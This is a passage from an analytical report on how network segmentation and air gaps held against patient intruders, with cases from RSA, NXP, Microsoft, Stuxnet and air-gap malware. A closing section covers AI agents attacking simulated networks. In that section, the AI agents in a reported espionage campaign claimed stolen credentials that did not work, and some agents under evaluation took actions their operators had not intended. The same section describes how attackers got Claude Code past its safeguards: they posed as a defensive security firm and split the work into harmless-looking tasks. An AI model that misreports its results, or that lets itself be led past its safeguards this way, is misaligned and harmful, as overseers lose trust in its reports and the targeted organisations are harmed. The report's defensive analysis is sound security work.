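RSA's security chief said that no attack on a customer succeeded, and that the attempts came after RSA had issued its warning. If that is right, prompt disclosure helped limit the damage. RSA still suffered much of the harm of a total loss, because it couldn't show its customers that the key was safe. *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) reports that Coviello was ready to replace the tokens of "virtually every customer we have".

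On a flat network the intruders would have reached the seeds more easily, and they might have taken the whole file and the key. Curry says they got about half the file. RSA kept the other half because of an attentive employee, and may have kept the key because it was stored elsewhere. Isolating the server only delayed the intruders while they looked for the connection.

### Two years of ordinary logins at NXP

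NXP is a large Dutch chip manufacturer. The Dutch newspaper NRC revealed in 2023 that a hacking group linked to China, usually called Chimera, had been inside its network from late 2017 until early 2020.

The group logged in as NXP employees. NL Times' *Chinese spies had acces to Dutch chip maker NXP's systems* reports that the group got account details from earlier leaks at services such as LinkedIn and Facebook, and worked out passwords by brute force, or mass guessing. It then turned to protected servers in search of chip designs and trade secrets, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable.

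NXP required a second proof of identity at login, so a leaked password alone should not have been enough to get in. SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* reports that the hackers got around this by changing phone numbers. A code sent to a phone proves only that someone controls the number on file, so the protection depended on how well NXP controlled who could edit that number.

An investigation at another company exposed the hackers in NXP's network. Hackers broke into the reservation systems of Transavia, a Dutch airline, in September 2019. The security company Fox-IT investigated and saw the intruders connecting to internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* reports that the NXP breach had gone undetected until then.

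A rough calculation gives an idea of how little NXP could see. If the group came back once a month, it would have made about 27 visits. With a 2.5% chance of discovery on each visit, it would have had an even chance of going unnoticed throughout. With a 10% chance on each visit, that would have fallen to about 6%.

A stay of this length was not unusual for the group. Fox-IT and its parent company, NCC Group, have seen it go undetected for up to three years, Security Magazine reports, and they warn earlier victims that it may still be there "looking for your most recent crown jewels". Three years is the longest stay they mention, and the average may be much shorter. Duo's *Attackers Eyeing Cloud Platforms* describes the group collecting data patiently and sending it out gradually, which would avoid the kind of alarm that caught the thieves at RSA. Spread evenly over 27 months, 100 GB is about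 120 MB a day, less than many employees send in ordinary work.

NXP has confirmed that the hackers took intellectual property but says they caused no material damage. The company has an interest in saying so, and the full extent of the theft is undisclosed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) adds that the group monitored employees' communications, which would have helped it learn what was worth taking next. The group would have reached the designs sooner on a flat network. Outsiders cannot tell whether NXP's protected servers stopped the hackers from taking anything they would eventually have taken from a flat network.

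### Microsoft's signing key

When someone logs in to a Microsoft mail account, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret cryptographic key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords.

Two boundaries should have limited what a thief could do. The first was the isolation of the system that held the keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes a restricted environment whose staff pass background checks, log in from secured workstations with hardware tokens, and can't use email or browse the web there. By policy, key material should never leave it. The second was a limit on what each key could open. Microsoft had separate keys for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and for company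 and government accounts, and a consumer key should have opened only consumer mail.

In 2023 hackers with a stolen consumer key read the mail of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and places it in China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account. The Board, a US government body with members from industry as well as government, interviewed Microsoft and several of the victims. The two sources together give this sequence:

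| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft creates the consumer signing key |
| September 2018 | Microsoft starts listing consumer and enterprise keys in one shared place |
| March 2021 | Microsoft's planned date for retiring the key, which it postpones |
| April 2021 | The consumer signing system crashes |
| April to August 2021 | Storm-0558 is inside Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account |
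| 2022 | Microsoft's mail systems start using the shared list of keys |
| 15 May 2023 | Earliest published date on which Storm-0558 reads customers' mail |
| 16 June 2023 | The State Department alerts Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft invalidates the key |

The rule about consumer keys failed because of a well-documented mistake at Microsoft, not an attack. The company's software libraries checked that a signature was genuine but not whether it came from a consumer or an enterprise key. The mail developers assumed the libraries checked both, so when they switched to the shared list in 2022, a consumer key could open government mail.

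If Storm-0558 stole the key in 2021, it probably couldn't have used it on government mail then. The key became far more valuable a year later, when a team at Microsoft made a separate change. A patient thief can keep a stolen secret until a change like that makes it more useful. The crossing model leaves this out because it treats the value of a compartment's contents as fixed.

### How far Microsoft proved its explanation

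Nobody has established how the key got out of the isolated environment. In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation, though it had no logs of the theft itself. In this account, the signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of its memory that engineers use to diagnose crashes. Dumps should leave out secrets, but a software fault let the key into this one. Staff then moved the dump to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, and Microsoft's scanners did not detect the key. Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account that had access to that environment.

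The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had no logs or other evidence showing that the key was ever in a crash dump. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate. It corrected the post the following March, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

In the correction, Microsoft says it has not found a dump containing the key. It also withdraws part of its earlier explanation, saying the software fault affected only whether the dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key could be in it. Microsoft had called moving dumps out "consistent with" its standard process, and now says it meant only that nothing prohibited this at the time. It still thinks that key material left through operational errors and that the hackers found it through the engineer's account.

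Microsoft's leading explanation requires that the key was in a crash dump, the dump left the environment, the scanners missed the key, the engineer's account could reach the dump, and Storm-0558 found and copied it. If each of these five events had an independent 50% chance, all five would happen about 3% of the time. The explanation could still be correct, because somebody did obtain the key and the alternatives are unlikely too. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider who took the key when it was created and a quantum computer powerful enough to calculate it. With so many hypotheses, the leading one can have well under a 50% chance of being correct.

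The link to 2021 is also an inference. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected because it knows of no other time when Storm-0558 was in its network. Some circumstantial evidence supports the connection. In 2021 the group searched internal documents for information about identity systems. Google has also linked at least one entity tied to the group to the hackers who attacked RSA, which suggests a long interest in login secrets.

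What the theft shows about segmentation depends on which explanation is right. If the key left in a crash dump, the isolated environment kept the intruders out, but ordinary engineering work moved the key to where they could reach it. If they broke into the signing system directly, they defeated the strictest kind of isolation a large company uses. Microsoft found no sign of a break-in there, which makes the crash dump more likely. But many of its logs had expired, so this evidence is modest and doesn't rule out a direct break-in.

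The corporate perimeter also leaked in the other direction, letting the hackers in through an engineer's account. The engineer came from a company Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then supplied credentials that let the device onto the corporate network. The hackers captured one of the engineer's tokens and used it to log in.

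### Detection by the people whose mail was read

Microsoft had not noticed that its key was missing when the State Department detected someone reading the department's mail. The department had paid for a more expensive licence that included logs of each time a program opened messages in a mailbox. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared this activity with what was normal. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June, a day after the first anomalies.

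Few other organisations could have done this. The Commerce Department lacked the licence and learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft first told it that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but records later showed access from 6 June. The campaign may also have begun before 15 May, because the relevant logs were normally kept for only 30 days.

With the key and the flaw, Storm-0558 could open essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's hosted email service, and the key might have worked on other cloud applications as well. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department and got into 503 personal accounts in addition to the 22 organisations. Microsoft thinks the group limited itself to reduce the risk of detection. If so, that risk limited the loss more than any network boundary did once the key was stolen. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not rule out that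 the group had taken other keys, so it is unclear whether the isolated environment protected any that a flat network would have lost.

The State Department's alarm worked because anyone using a stolen signing key has to present a forged token to a real mail service, which can keep a record. A stolen SecurID seed is also useful only against a real service that can record its use. But a thief can study a stolen chip design in private, and the same is true of model weights and research insights, so NXP is the closest of the three precedents for an AI developer.

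### What better boundaries would have changed

The RSA breach is the clearest case for better segmentation. If RSA had removed the last connection to the seeds, the thieves could not have copied them over the network. They would have had to cross a real air gap, as some state hackers have done.

An organisation can find such a connection only if it tests the right pair of machines. A network of 5,000 machines has about 12.5 million pairs, so Dube's test of 97 random pairs would find a single forgotten connection about once in 129,000 tries. Testing the seed server against each of the other 4,999 machines would find the connection if it were inside the network. A company with a few extremely valuable machines should test those first.

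Stronger isolation of Microsoft's signing system would have made little difference if the key left in a file that engineers moved themselves. Suppose engineers take 1,000 files a year out of an isolated environment for debugging, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a secret that the scanners miss. The chance that at least one secret gets out that year is 63%. Cutting the number of files to 100 lowers it to about 10%. Microsoft now prohibits taking crash dumps out of production. A ban slows engineers down, however, and people under pressure to fix an outage will ask for exceptions, which brings back the problem RSA had.

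Two other measures would have limited the damage however the key was obtained. If the mail systems had rejected consumer keys, the 22 organisations would have been safe from this method, though the 503 personal accounts would still have been exposed. If Microsoft had retired the key in March 2021 as planned, tokens forged with it in 2023 would have failed against both groups. Retiring a key on schedule is like the reset without an alarm in the FlipIt game, because it shuts out an intruder even if nobody has noticed the theft. Microsoft replaced its enterprise keys automatically but its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing consumer keys after the manual process led to a major outage. It had no alert for old keys.

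NXP couldn't undo the theft, because a company can't cancel a stolen copy of a chip design. A second login factor that a thief can't redirect by changing a phone number would have blocked the route that SC Media describes. More network segmentation would have helped less against an intruder who logs in as an employee allowed to move between segments.

Dividing the designs by project would have limited what each stolen account could open. Suppose NXP had 20 equally sized projects, each employee could see one, and the hackers took over one random account a month. With the first account, they would have seen 5% of the designs, and after 27 months, about 75%. If NXP had evicted them after six months, they would have seen about 26%.

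## Air-gapped networks that were breached

RSA meant to isolate its seed server completely but left one connection in place. A true air gap is the strongest form of segmentation because it has no network connection, so an intruder needs something physical to cross it, such as a USB drive, a laptop or a person. If a patient state can eventually get through every boundary, it should be able to get through air gaps, and several states apparently have.

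What intruders gained from breaching air-gapped networks depended on their goal. A saboteur has to get in and disrupt something inside, but a thief also has to get data out. Stealing a lot of data depends on a physical carrier that moves rarely and that guards can inspect.

### Getting in

The security company ESET (2021) counted 17 known sets of malware built to spy on air-gapped networks, four of which had surfaced in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows machines and used USB drives to cross the gap. Academic researchers have demonstrated many other physical ways to leak data from an isolated computer, but ESET found no publicly documented attack that used one.

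In most of the 17, the intruder first infects an ordinary internet-connected machine, often by email. When somebody plugs a drive into that machine, the malware infects the drive, and that person then carries it to the air-gapped network. In the rarer "offline" kind, someone on site seems to have prepared the drive and collected the results. The Hacker News (2021) names Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron as examples.

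How long an air gap holds depends largely on how often staff carry devices across it. Suppose every drive carried across is infected and compromises the network. If someone takes a drive across once a month on average, at random times, an intruder who waits 122 days, the median dwell time for espionage, has a 98% chance of getting in. If someone does so once every three years, the chance is about 10%.

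In October 2008, NSA analysts found malware called agent.btz on the classified US military network that carries secret material for the Defense and State departments. It had also reached the separate top-secret network. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reports that someone in Afghanistan had most likely used a thumb drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never found the original infected one. They also couldn't determine how long the malware had been there, although a Finnish security firm had seen it on a NATO government's military computers that June.

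Officials disagreed about whether anyone had aimed the 2008 malware at the Pentagon. In *Defending a New Domain* (2010), William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, blamed a foreign intelligence agency that he did not name. But *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that officers who worked on the clean-up weren't sure. The malware was a variant of a worm that Symantec had rated a very low risk. If the doubters are right, the breach is stronger evidence against air gaps, because a common worm crossed one without anyone directing it.

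Stuxnet was a deliberate attack that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has published two different accounts of how it got there. In the first, summarised in NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence visited several times and then brought the virus in on a USB stick around September 2007. In the second, summarised in DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024), the engineer was a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, whom Dutch intelligence had recruited in 2005. According to NL Times, the virus was probably inside a water pump he installed, and it is unclear whether he knew.

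The two versions differ on who the man was and what carried the virus, and both rely heavily on intelligence sources. In both, someone with a reason to be on the site got the virus inside. If the 2024 account is right, about two years passed between his recruitment and the virus's release, which is the best public figure for how long it took to cross the air gap.

The security company Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), which covers later versions, gives much shorter times. Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the machines it had infected, so Symantec could trace 12,000 infections back to ten first infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Those ten came between 12 hours and 28 days after the attackers had built the program, with an average of 19 days. NL Times describes the five as companies that supplied industrial systems to nuclear facilities. The 19 days are therefore the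 average time taken to infect a supplier, and the virus still had to travel from there to the plant.

### Acting without instructions

An intruder on an ordinary network explores it, sends back what they find and changes plans, as CISA's red team did repeatedly at the federal agency. Malware on an isolated machine has to be programmed in advance with what to do.

Symantec concluded that Stuxnet's target computer probably had no route to the internet, so the attackers built everything needed for the sabotage into the program. It had to recognise the right industrial equipment, change how that equipment ran and hide the change from the operators. Symantec estimated that this took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers, with a copy of the plant's equipment to test on. A government can easily afford that, so an air gap would have to make the attack much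 more expensive to deter one.

The attackers also needed to get information about the plant's equipment out before they could sabotage it. In the 2019 account, the engineer gathered details of the control systems on earlier visits, and the Americans and Israelis used them to adapt the virus. A technician could have carried much of this information in his head.

About half of the 17 toolsets ESET studied could send data out but couldn't receive commands, so their operators couldn't update them. These toolsets did a fixed job, usually searching for documents. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, such as copying files of a certain type. In the crossing model, intruders who learn from each boundary get through the next one faster. Behind an air gap, they learn only as quickly as someone carries a drive back and forth.

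Agent.btz tried to contact a controlling computer for instructions about which files to take, and an NSA analyst noticed the signals. On a network with almost no route to the internet, a program trying to reach the internet is conspicuous, so the gap helped detect the intrusion as well as block traffic. Officials told Nakashima that they had no evidence that agent.btz ever reached its controller or delivered any secret documents. In his article, Lynn claims only that data "could be transferred" to foreign servers.

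The air gap did not slow the malware once it was inside. The NSA team briefed its director on 24 October and by the next afternoon had tested a program that answered the malware's signals and made it go dormant. Cleaning the networks took nearly 14 months, according to Shachtman. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month. An isolated network can have as little internal segmentation as any other, and this one had users in several war zones.

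The military also banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. People who work on an isolated network still need material from elsewhere, and if they have no approved way to get it, they will carry it in.

### Bringing data out

*Mind The Gap* (2024), a paper on leaking data from isolated machines, describes getting data out as "a more challenging problem" than getting in. The best recent evidence comes from GoldenJackal, a spying group. ESET found the group's tools on computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. It also found them at a government organisation in an EU country. The group attacked that organisation repeatedly from May 2022 to March 2024. ESET couldn't establish how the group first got into either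 the embassy or the organisation.

At the embassy, the malware moved on a USB drive that staff used in both connected and isolated computers. ESET's reconstruction has these steps:

1. The drive carries the malware from a connected computer to an isolated one.
2. On its return, it brings back a description of the isolated computer, which the connected one sends to the attackers.
3. On the next trip in, it carries programs that the attackers have chosen for that computer.
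4. On the next trip out, it can carry stolen files.

The first document therefore leaves after the drive has made at least two round trips. At one round trip a week, that takes about two weeks, and each later change of instructions takes up to another week.

ESET never saw the component that copied files from the isolated computer onto the drive. It inferred that one must exist because another tool, on the connected side, collected files from drives and sent them away. Similarly, Schneier notes in *Ramsay Malware* that ESET could not determine how the operators of Ramsay, an earlier toolset, got data back from isolated machines. How intruders got in is therefore better documented than how they got data out, even in cases that experts count as air-gap espionage.

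In the European case, one of the group's tools copied documents from any USB drive plugged into an infected computer with an internet connection. It took recent files of up to 20 MB, and files of any size or age whose names suggested passwords or keys. If the drive came from an isolated network, an employee had already carried the documents out, so the group didn't need to cross the air gap.

| Target | What carried the malware in | Time | What came out |
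|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, 2007 | An engineer with access to the site | About two years from recruitment to release | System details beforehand, in the 2019 account |
| US classified networks, 2008 | A thumb drive, probably an unwitting user's | Entry date unknown; nearly 14 months to remove | No evidence that anything did |
| Embassy in Belarus, 2019 | A USB drive shared with connected computers | Tools seen over two months in 2019, and again in 2021 | Probably documents, volume unknown |
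| EU government organisation, 2022–2024 | Unknown | Repeated attacks over 22 months | Tools took documents and email from connected machines and drives; volume unknown |

None of these cases has a published total for stolen data, but a simple calculation shows how the size of a theft affects its chance of success. Suppose a thief wants a one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a large model's weights, and can hide 32 GB on a drive that makes one round trip a week. The file needs 32 loads, the first leaving on the second trip out and the last on the 33rd, so the theft takes almost eight months. If guards check the drive whenever it enters or leaves, and each check has an independent 10% chance of catching something, the first load gets out undetected 66% of the time and the whole file about 0.1% of the time.

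Assuming that each load has an independent chance of being caught overstates the defender's odds. A scanner that doesn't recognise the malware on the first load will probably miss it on the 66th, so the chance of losing the whole file is much closer to the chance of losing the first load. But a person can also notice that a drive is oddly full or that copying takes longer than it should, and both signs become more noticeable as the volume grows. A page of research insights fits in the first load and produces neither sign.

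A willing insider removes most of these obstacles. A one-terabyte drive can hold the whole file, and at 100 MB per second copying it takes under three hours. The Pentagon built defences after agent.btz, but Nakashima notes that they did not prevent the transfer of "massive amounts of information" from a classified network to WikiLeaks soon afterwards. The US government blamed an army intelligence analyst, Chelsea Manning, and a court-martial convicted her in 2013. Manning already had access, and hers was the largest removal in this record. Agent.btz is not known to have taken anything.

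Air-gap malware can give an intruder standing access. ESET found that several of the 17 toolsets it studied had been active for many years before anyone exposed them, and GoldenJackal returned to the same embassy. A drive that brings out a few new documents each week for two years gives standing access, though at a low rate. That would suit a spy who wants to follow a government's correspondence or a laboratory's ideas, but it would be a poor way to steal a very large file.

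### One-way links

Some organisations replace hand-carried drives with a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Ordinary network connections need replies, so a computer on each side handles those locally. The sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived, so it usually repeats the data or adds extra information that lets the receiver repair errors.

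A firewall rule that allows only outgoing connections is weaker than a data diode, because replies come back through those connections and an intruder who takes over the firewall can change the rule. Salt Typhoon changed such rules on routers. A diode's receiving side has no transmitter, and an intruder can't install one remotely.

The direction of the link decides what it protects:

- A diode that points outwards lets a power plant send sensor readings to its head office while nothing comes back. It protects the equipment from commands sent over the link, but it does nothing for the secrecy of the plant's data.
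- A diode that points inwards lets an intelligence agency bring public material into a classified network while nothing leaves. It protects secrets, but an infected file can still come in with the rest.

An inward diode stops data from leaving over the link, but malware could still enter through it and damage systems or delete data. It therefore protects much better against theft than against sabotage. An organisation that installs one diode in each direction has recreated a two-way connection and has to rely on the checks it places at each end.

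A data diode doesn't help if staff keep carrying drives. It would have blocked none of the 17 toolsets in ESET's review, since all of them crossed by USB, and it would not have kept an engineer's pump out of Natanz. Its main benefit in these cases would have been to reduce resistance to banning drives, because the officers who objected to the thumb-drive ban needed a way to move imagery and reports, and an approved inward link provides one. An approved route for results that have to leave the isolated network is harder to provide, which is one reason proposals for AI developers cap outgoing data.

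### How much the record leaves out

Security companies find most new malware through reports that their products send from customers' machines. ESET points out that isolated machines send none, which it calls a significant blind spot. Governments also have little reason to announce breaches of classified networks.

ESET's list of 17 toolsets can be used to estimate roughly how many are missing from it. Three of the 17 are included only because of the Vault 7 leak, a set of CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. According to the documents, the three were in use between 2013 and 2016, but ESET had found no samples of them in the wild. If researchers had a 50% chance of catching any given toolset, they would miss all three 12.5% of the time. With a 10% chance, they would miss all three 73% of the time, which is about six times as likely. The 14 toolsets that researchers did find would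 imply about 140 in existence at the 10% rate and 28 at the 50% rate. Three tools from one unusually careful agency are too few to show which estimate is closer, but the true number is probably well above 17.

The known cases are also skewed towards noisy malware. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, about three years after its reported release at Natanz, when later versions had spread to tens of thousands of computers. As of February 2011, Symantec's oldest sample dated from June 2009. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* later described an older version that spread only through removable drives and shared project files. If the attackers had kept to that quieter method, outsiders might still not know about the operation.

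Failed attempts are missing too. A state that spent two years looking for a way into an isolated network and gave up would not publish the result, and the network's owner might never know. Nobody has counted air-gapped networks or the attempts against them, so the 17 toolsets show that an air gap can be crossed but not how often attempts succeed.

The gaps in the record matter more for theft than for sabotage, because a copied file attracts less attention than broken centrifuges. The lack of a known case in which malware carried a very large file across an air gap is thus only moderate evidence that it hasn't happened. A stronger reason to think it is rare is that moving that much data on devices people carry is slow and visible, a constraint that also applies to undiscovered operations.

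## AI agents attacking simulated multi-part networks

A patient intrusion takes a human team a lot of skilled labor. The testing company Irregular estimates in *Introducing SOLVE+* that a full offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months. Four operators working on one target for 122 days, Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage, would put in about 16 person-months. Even an intelligence service has a limited number of such people, so it has to choose its targets.

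An AI agent is a model that runs tools and acts on the results without a person directing each step. It can restart an attempt from the beginning, or leave a foothold alone for weeks, at very little cost. If agents can also cross internal network boundaries, patient intrusions will no longer be limited to states.

### A 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates people would need 20 hours to complete them. The AI model starts with access to the network, so the simulation tests movement inside it but not the initial break-in.

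AISI wanted to test whether models could chain steps across several machines and network segments. Subnets and credentials are the usual boundaries in such a network. A subnet is a block of addresses with a router or firewall at its edge. An intruder on an office machine may be unable to connect to a database until they take over another machine that has a route to it. Even then, the database may require a password, which the intruder has to find somewhere they can already reach.

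*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) describes how attackers crossed both boundaries in the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. They took over two web servers that faced the internet, found readable passwords on one of them, and used those to get into the databases. When the researchers' AI system attacked a replica of the network, it first took over the web server that gave it no further access and had to go back for the other.

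In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completion of The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No completions, 16 of 32 steps on average | None reported |
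| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported |

With only ten attempts, the newer Mythos version would do this much better on The Last Ones about 18% of the time by chance, even if the two versions were equally able. But it was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, so the improvement is probably real.

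A small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing a long attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed the attack 3 times in 10 would get each step right 96.3% of the time, and one that completed it 6 times in 10 would get each step right 98.4% of the time. Defenders can make the attack less likely to succeed by adding steps, but the benefit of each added step shrinks quickly as models become more reliable.

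Cooling Tower, AISI's operational-technology range, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier Mythos version got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure on the range was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI had also capped each attempt on its ranges at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and performance was still improving at that limit. Like a red team's end date, the cap leaves unknown how much further a longer attempt would have gone.

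AISI warns that its ranges are easier targets than real networks because they lack active defenders and defensive tools, and the models are not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. In the crossing-and-eviction model, these completion rates apply to a network with an eviction rate of zero.

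### Three directories and a faulty router

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported on a much harder range called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows directories for its corporate, management and research systems. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the machines run automated protection software. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

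The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI hadn't planted a route for them to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%.

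GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The runs are strong evidence that the models can defeat hardened Windows services, but much weaker evidence about network boundaries, because a misconfigured router let the models' connections pass as internal traffic. The models could reach protected services and the domain controllers without first taking over the outward-facing machines. If they could reach the research directory directly, they had no need to cross from the corporate one, so the runs may not have tested the benefit of giving a compartment its own directory, as Mandiant recommends for backup systems. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation in the next version and start models both outside and inside the network.

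Other conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulated environment.

In other respects the range was harder to attack than a real network. It had no real users or accumulated old systems, whereas CISA's team at the federal agency relied on a former employee's password file and on administrators' open sessions. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He added that the results are not evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

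The consultancy Booz Allen has tested AI models on a Windows network with some defences. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control of the domain. Booz Allen scored the models from network logs and intrusion sensors rather than the models' own claims, which makes the result more reliable. But the score measures how far each model got, not how quickly a defender could have evicted it. An addendum to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) revises the original rankings. The firm also has a commercial interest in the threat.

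Simulated networks don't always contain the agents. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes several incidents, including one of AISI's own, in which agents under evaluation took actions their operators had not intended.

### Do different layouts slow an agent down?

Singer and colleagues compared many more layouts than AISI, although with older models. They built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Some were based on reported breaches, and others used standard shapes, such as a star, a tree, or a chain in which each machine held a login for another.

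In the Incalmo system, a language model decides what to do next and conventional software carries it out. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo reached at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 when the same model issued its own commands. Incalmo's successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

The number of networks Incalmo successfully attacked is less decisive than it looks, because Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if Incalmo reached at least one target in at least one of five trials. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials in 28 networks. It also faced no defenders.

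The network layouts could not have stopped the agent either. The researchers generated 30 of the networks automatically, linking subnets at random and letting all traffic through each link, then used a program to confirm that every target had a valid attack path. The study therefore measures how well an agent finds a route that is known to exist, whereas the owner of a real network tries to leave no such route.

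The three networks where the system failed required one scan from outside and another from inside, and it didn't seem to account for an intruder seeing different machines from different places. Segmentation had hidden the inner machines from an attacker who looked only from outside. But Singer and colleagues think they can fix this by giving Incalmo's software information about segments and the firewalls between them, so this advantage for defenders may not last.

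Incalmo reached every target in only 9 networks and at least half of the targets in 21. This seems to support the view that segmentation stops a patient intruder rather than only slowing one. However, the planner sometimes stopped after reaching one target even though it could have asked for more paths, so the network boundaries were not the only reason it missed targets.

The software around the model mattered more than the model's size. Smaller models using the Incalmo software succeeded in nine of ten networks, while larger models issuing their own commands succeeded in two. AISI says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve on the Zero Energy results. Testing a model without such software may therefore overstate how long a boundary would delay a well-equipped intruder.

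A later study, *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), uses a Windows network with segmented subnets and varies the length of the attack route. One scenario has a single chain of moves within one domain, while the other has several stages and requires the agent to reach some machines through others it has compromised. Because the adversary follows a fixed workflow and the testbed contains leftover privileged credentials, the study is better evidence of how well an agent carries out a route than of whether it would find one in a network without such credentials.

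### An AI-run espionage campaign

The best-documented case outside a simulation is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods, says more cautiously that the group probably has links to China.

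The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests and by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but doesn't explain what stopped the others, so the case isn't evidence of how often segmentation held.

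Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Inside a victim's network, it collected credentials, tested which systems accepted them and mapped what each account could access. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to spread further, and the final choice of which data to take.

Those decisions took the human operator two to ten minutes in Anthropic's example of a break-in, while the AI worked for one to four hours. If each four-hour task needs ten minutes of review, one person could keep 24 tasks running at once.

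The AI also claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic was describing the models of 2025, though, and AISI's later ranges avoid the problem by checking whether the model actually reached its goal.

Anthropic makes the product the attackers used, and it ends its report by arguing that such models are crucial for defence. It could also see only what passed through Claude. But it describes the AI's errors in detail and admits that the attackers got past the safeguards, neither of which makes the product look good.

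### Shorter crossings and more attempts

Suppose an agent needs 15 hours to cross each boundary, roughly the time GPT-6.2 Astra took for a whole run of Zero Energy. If defenders take 20 days on average to evict an intruder, the agent has a 91% chance of crossing three boundaries. A human who needs 60 days per boundary has a 1.6% chance. To reduce the agent's chance to 1.6%, the defenders would have to evict it in about five hours on average.

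An intruder who has to stay hidden would probably need more than fifteen hours. GTG-1002's agents sent several requests per second at their peak, far faster than any employee works. An agent has to slow down to blend in, but AISI's ranges give agents no reason to do so.

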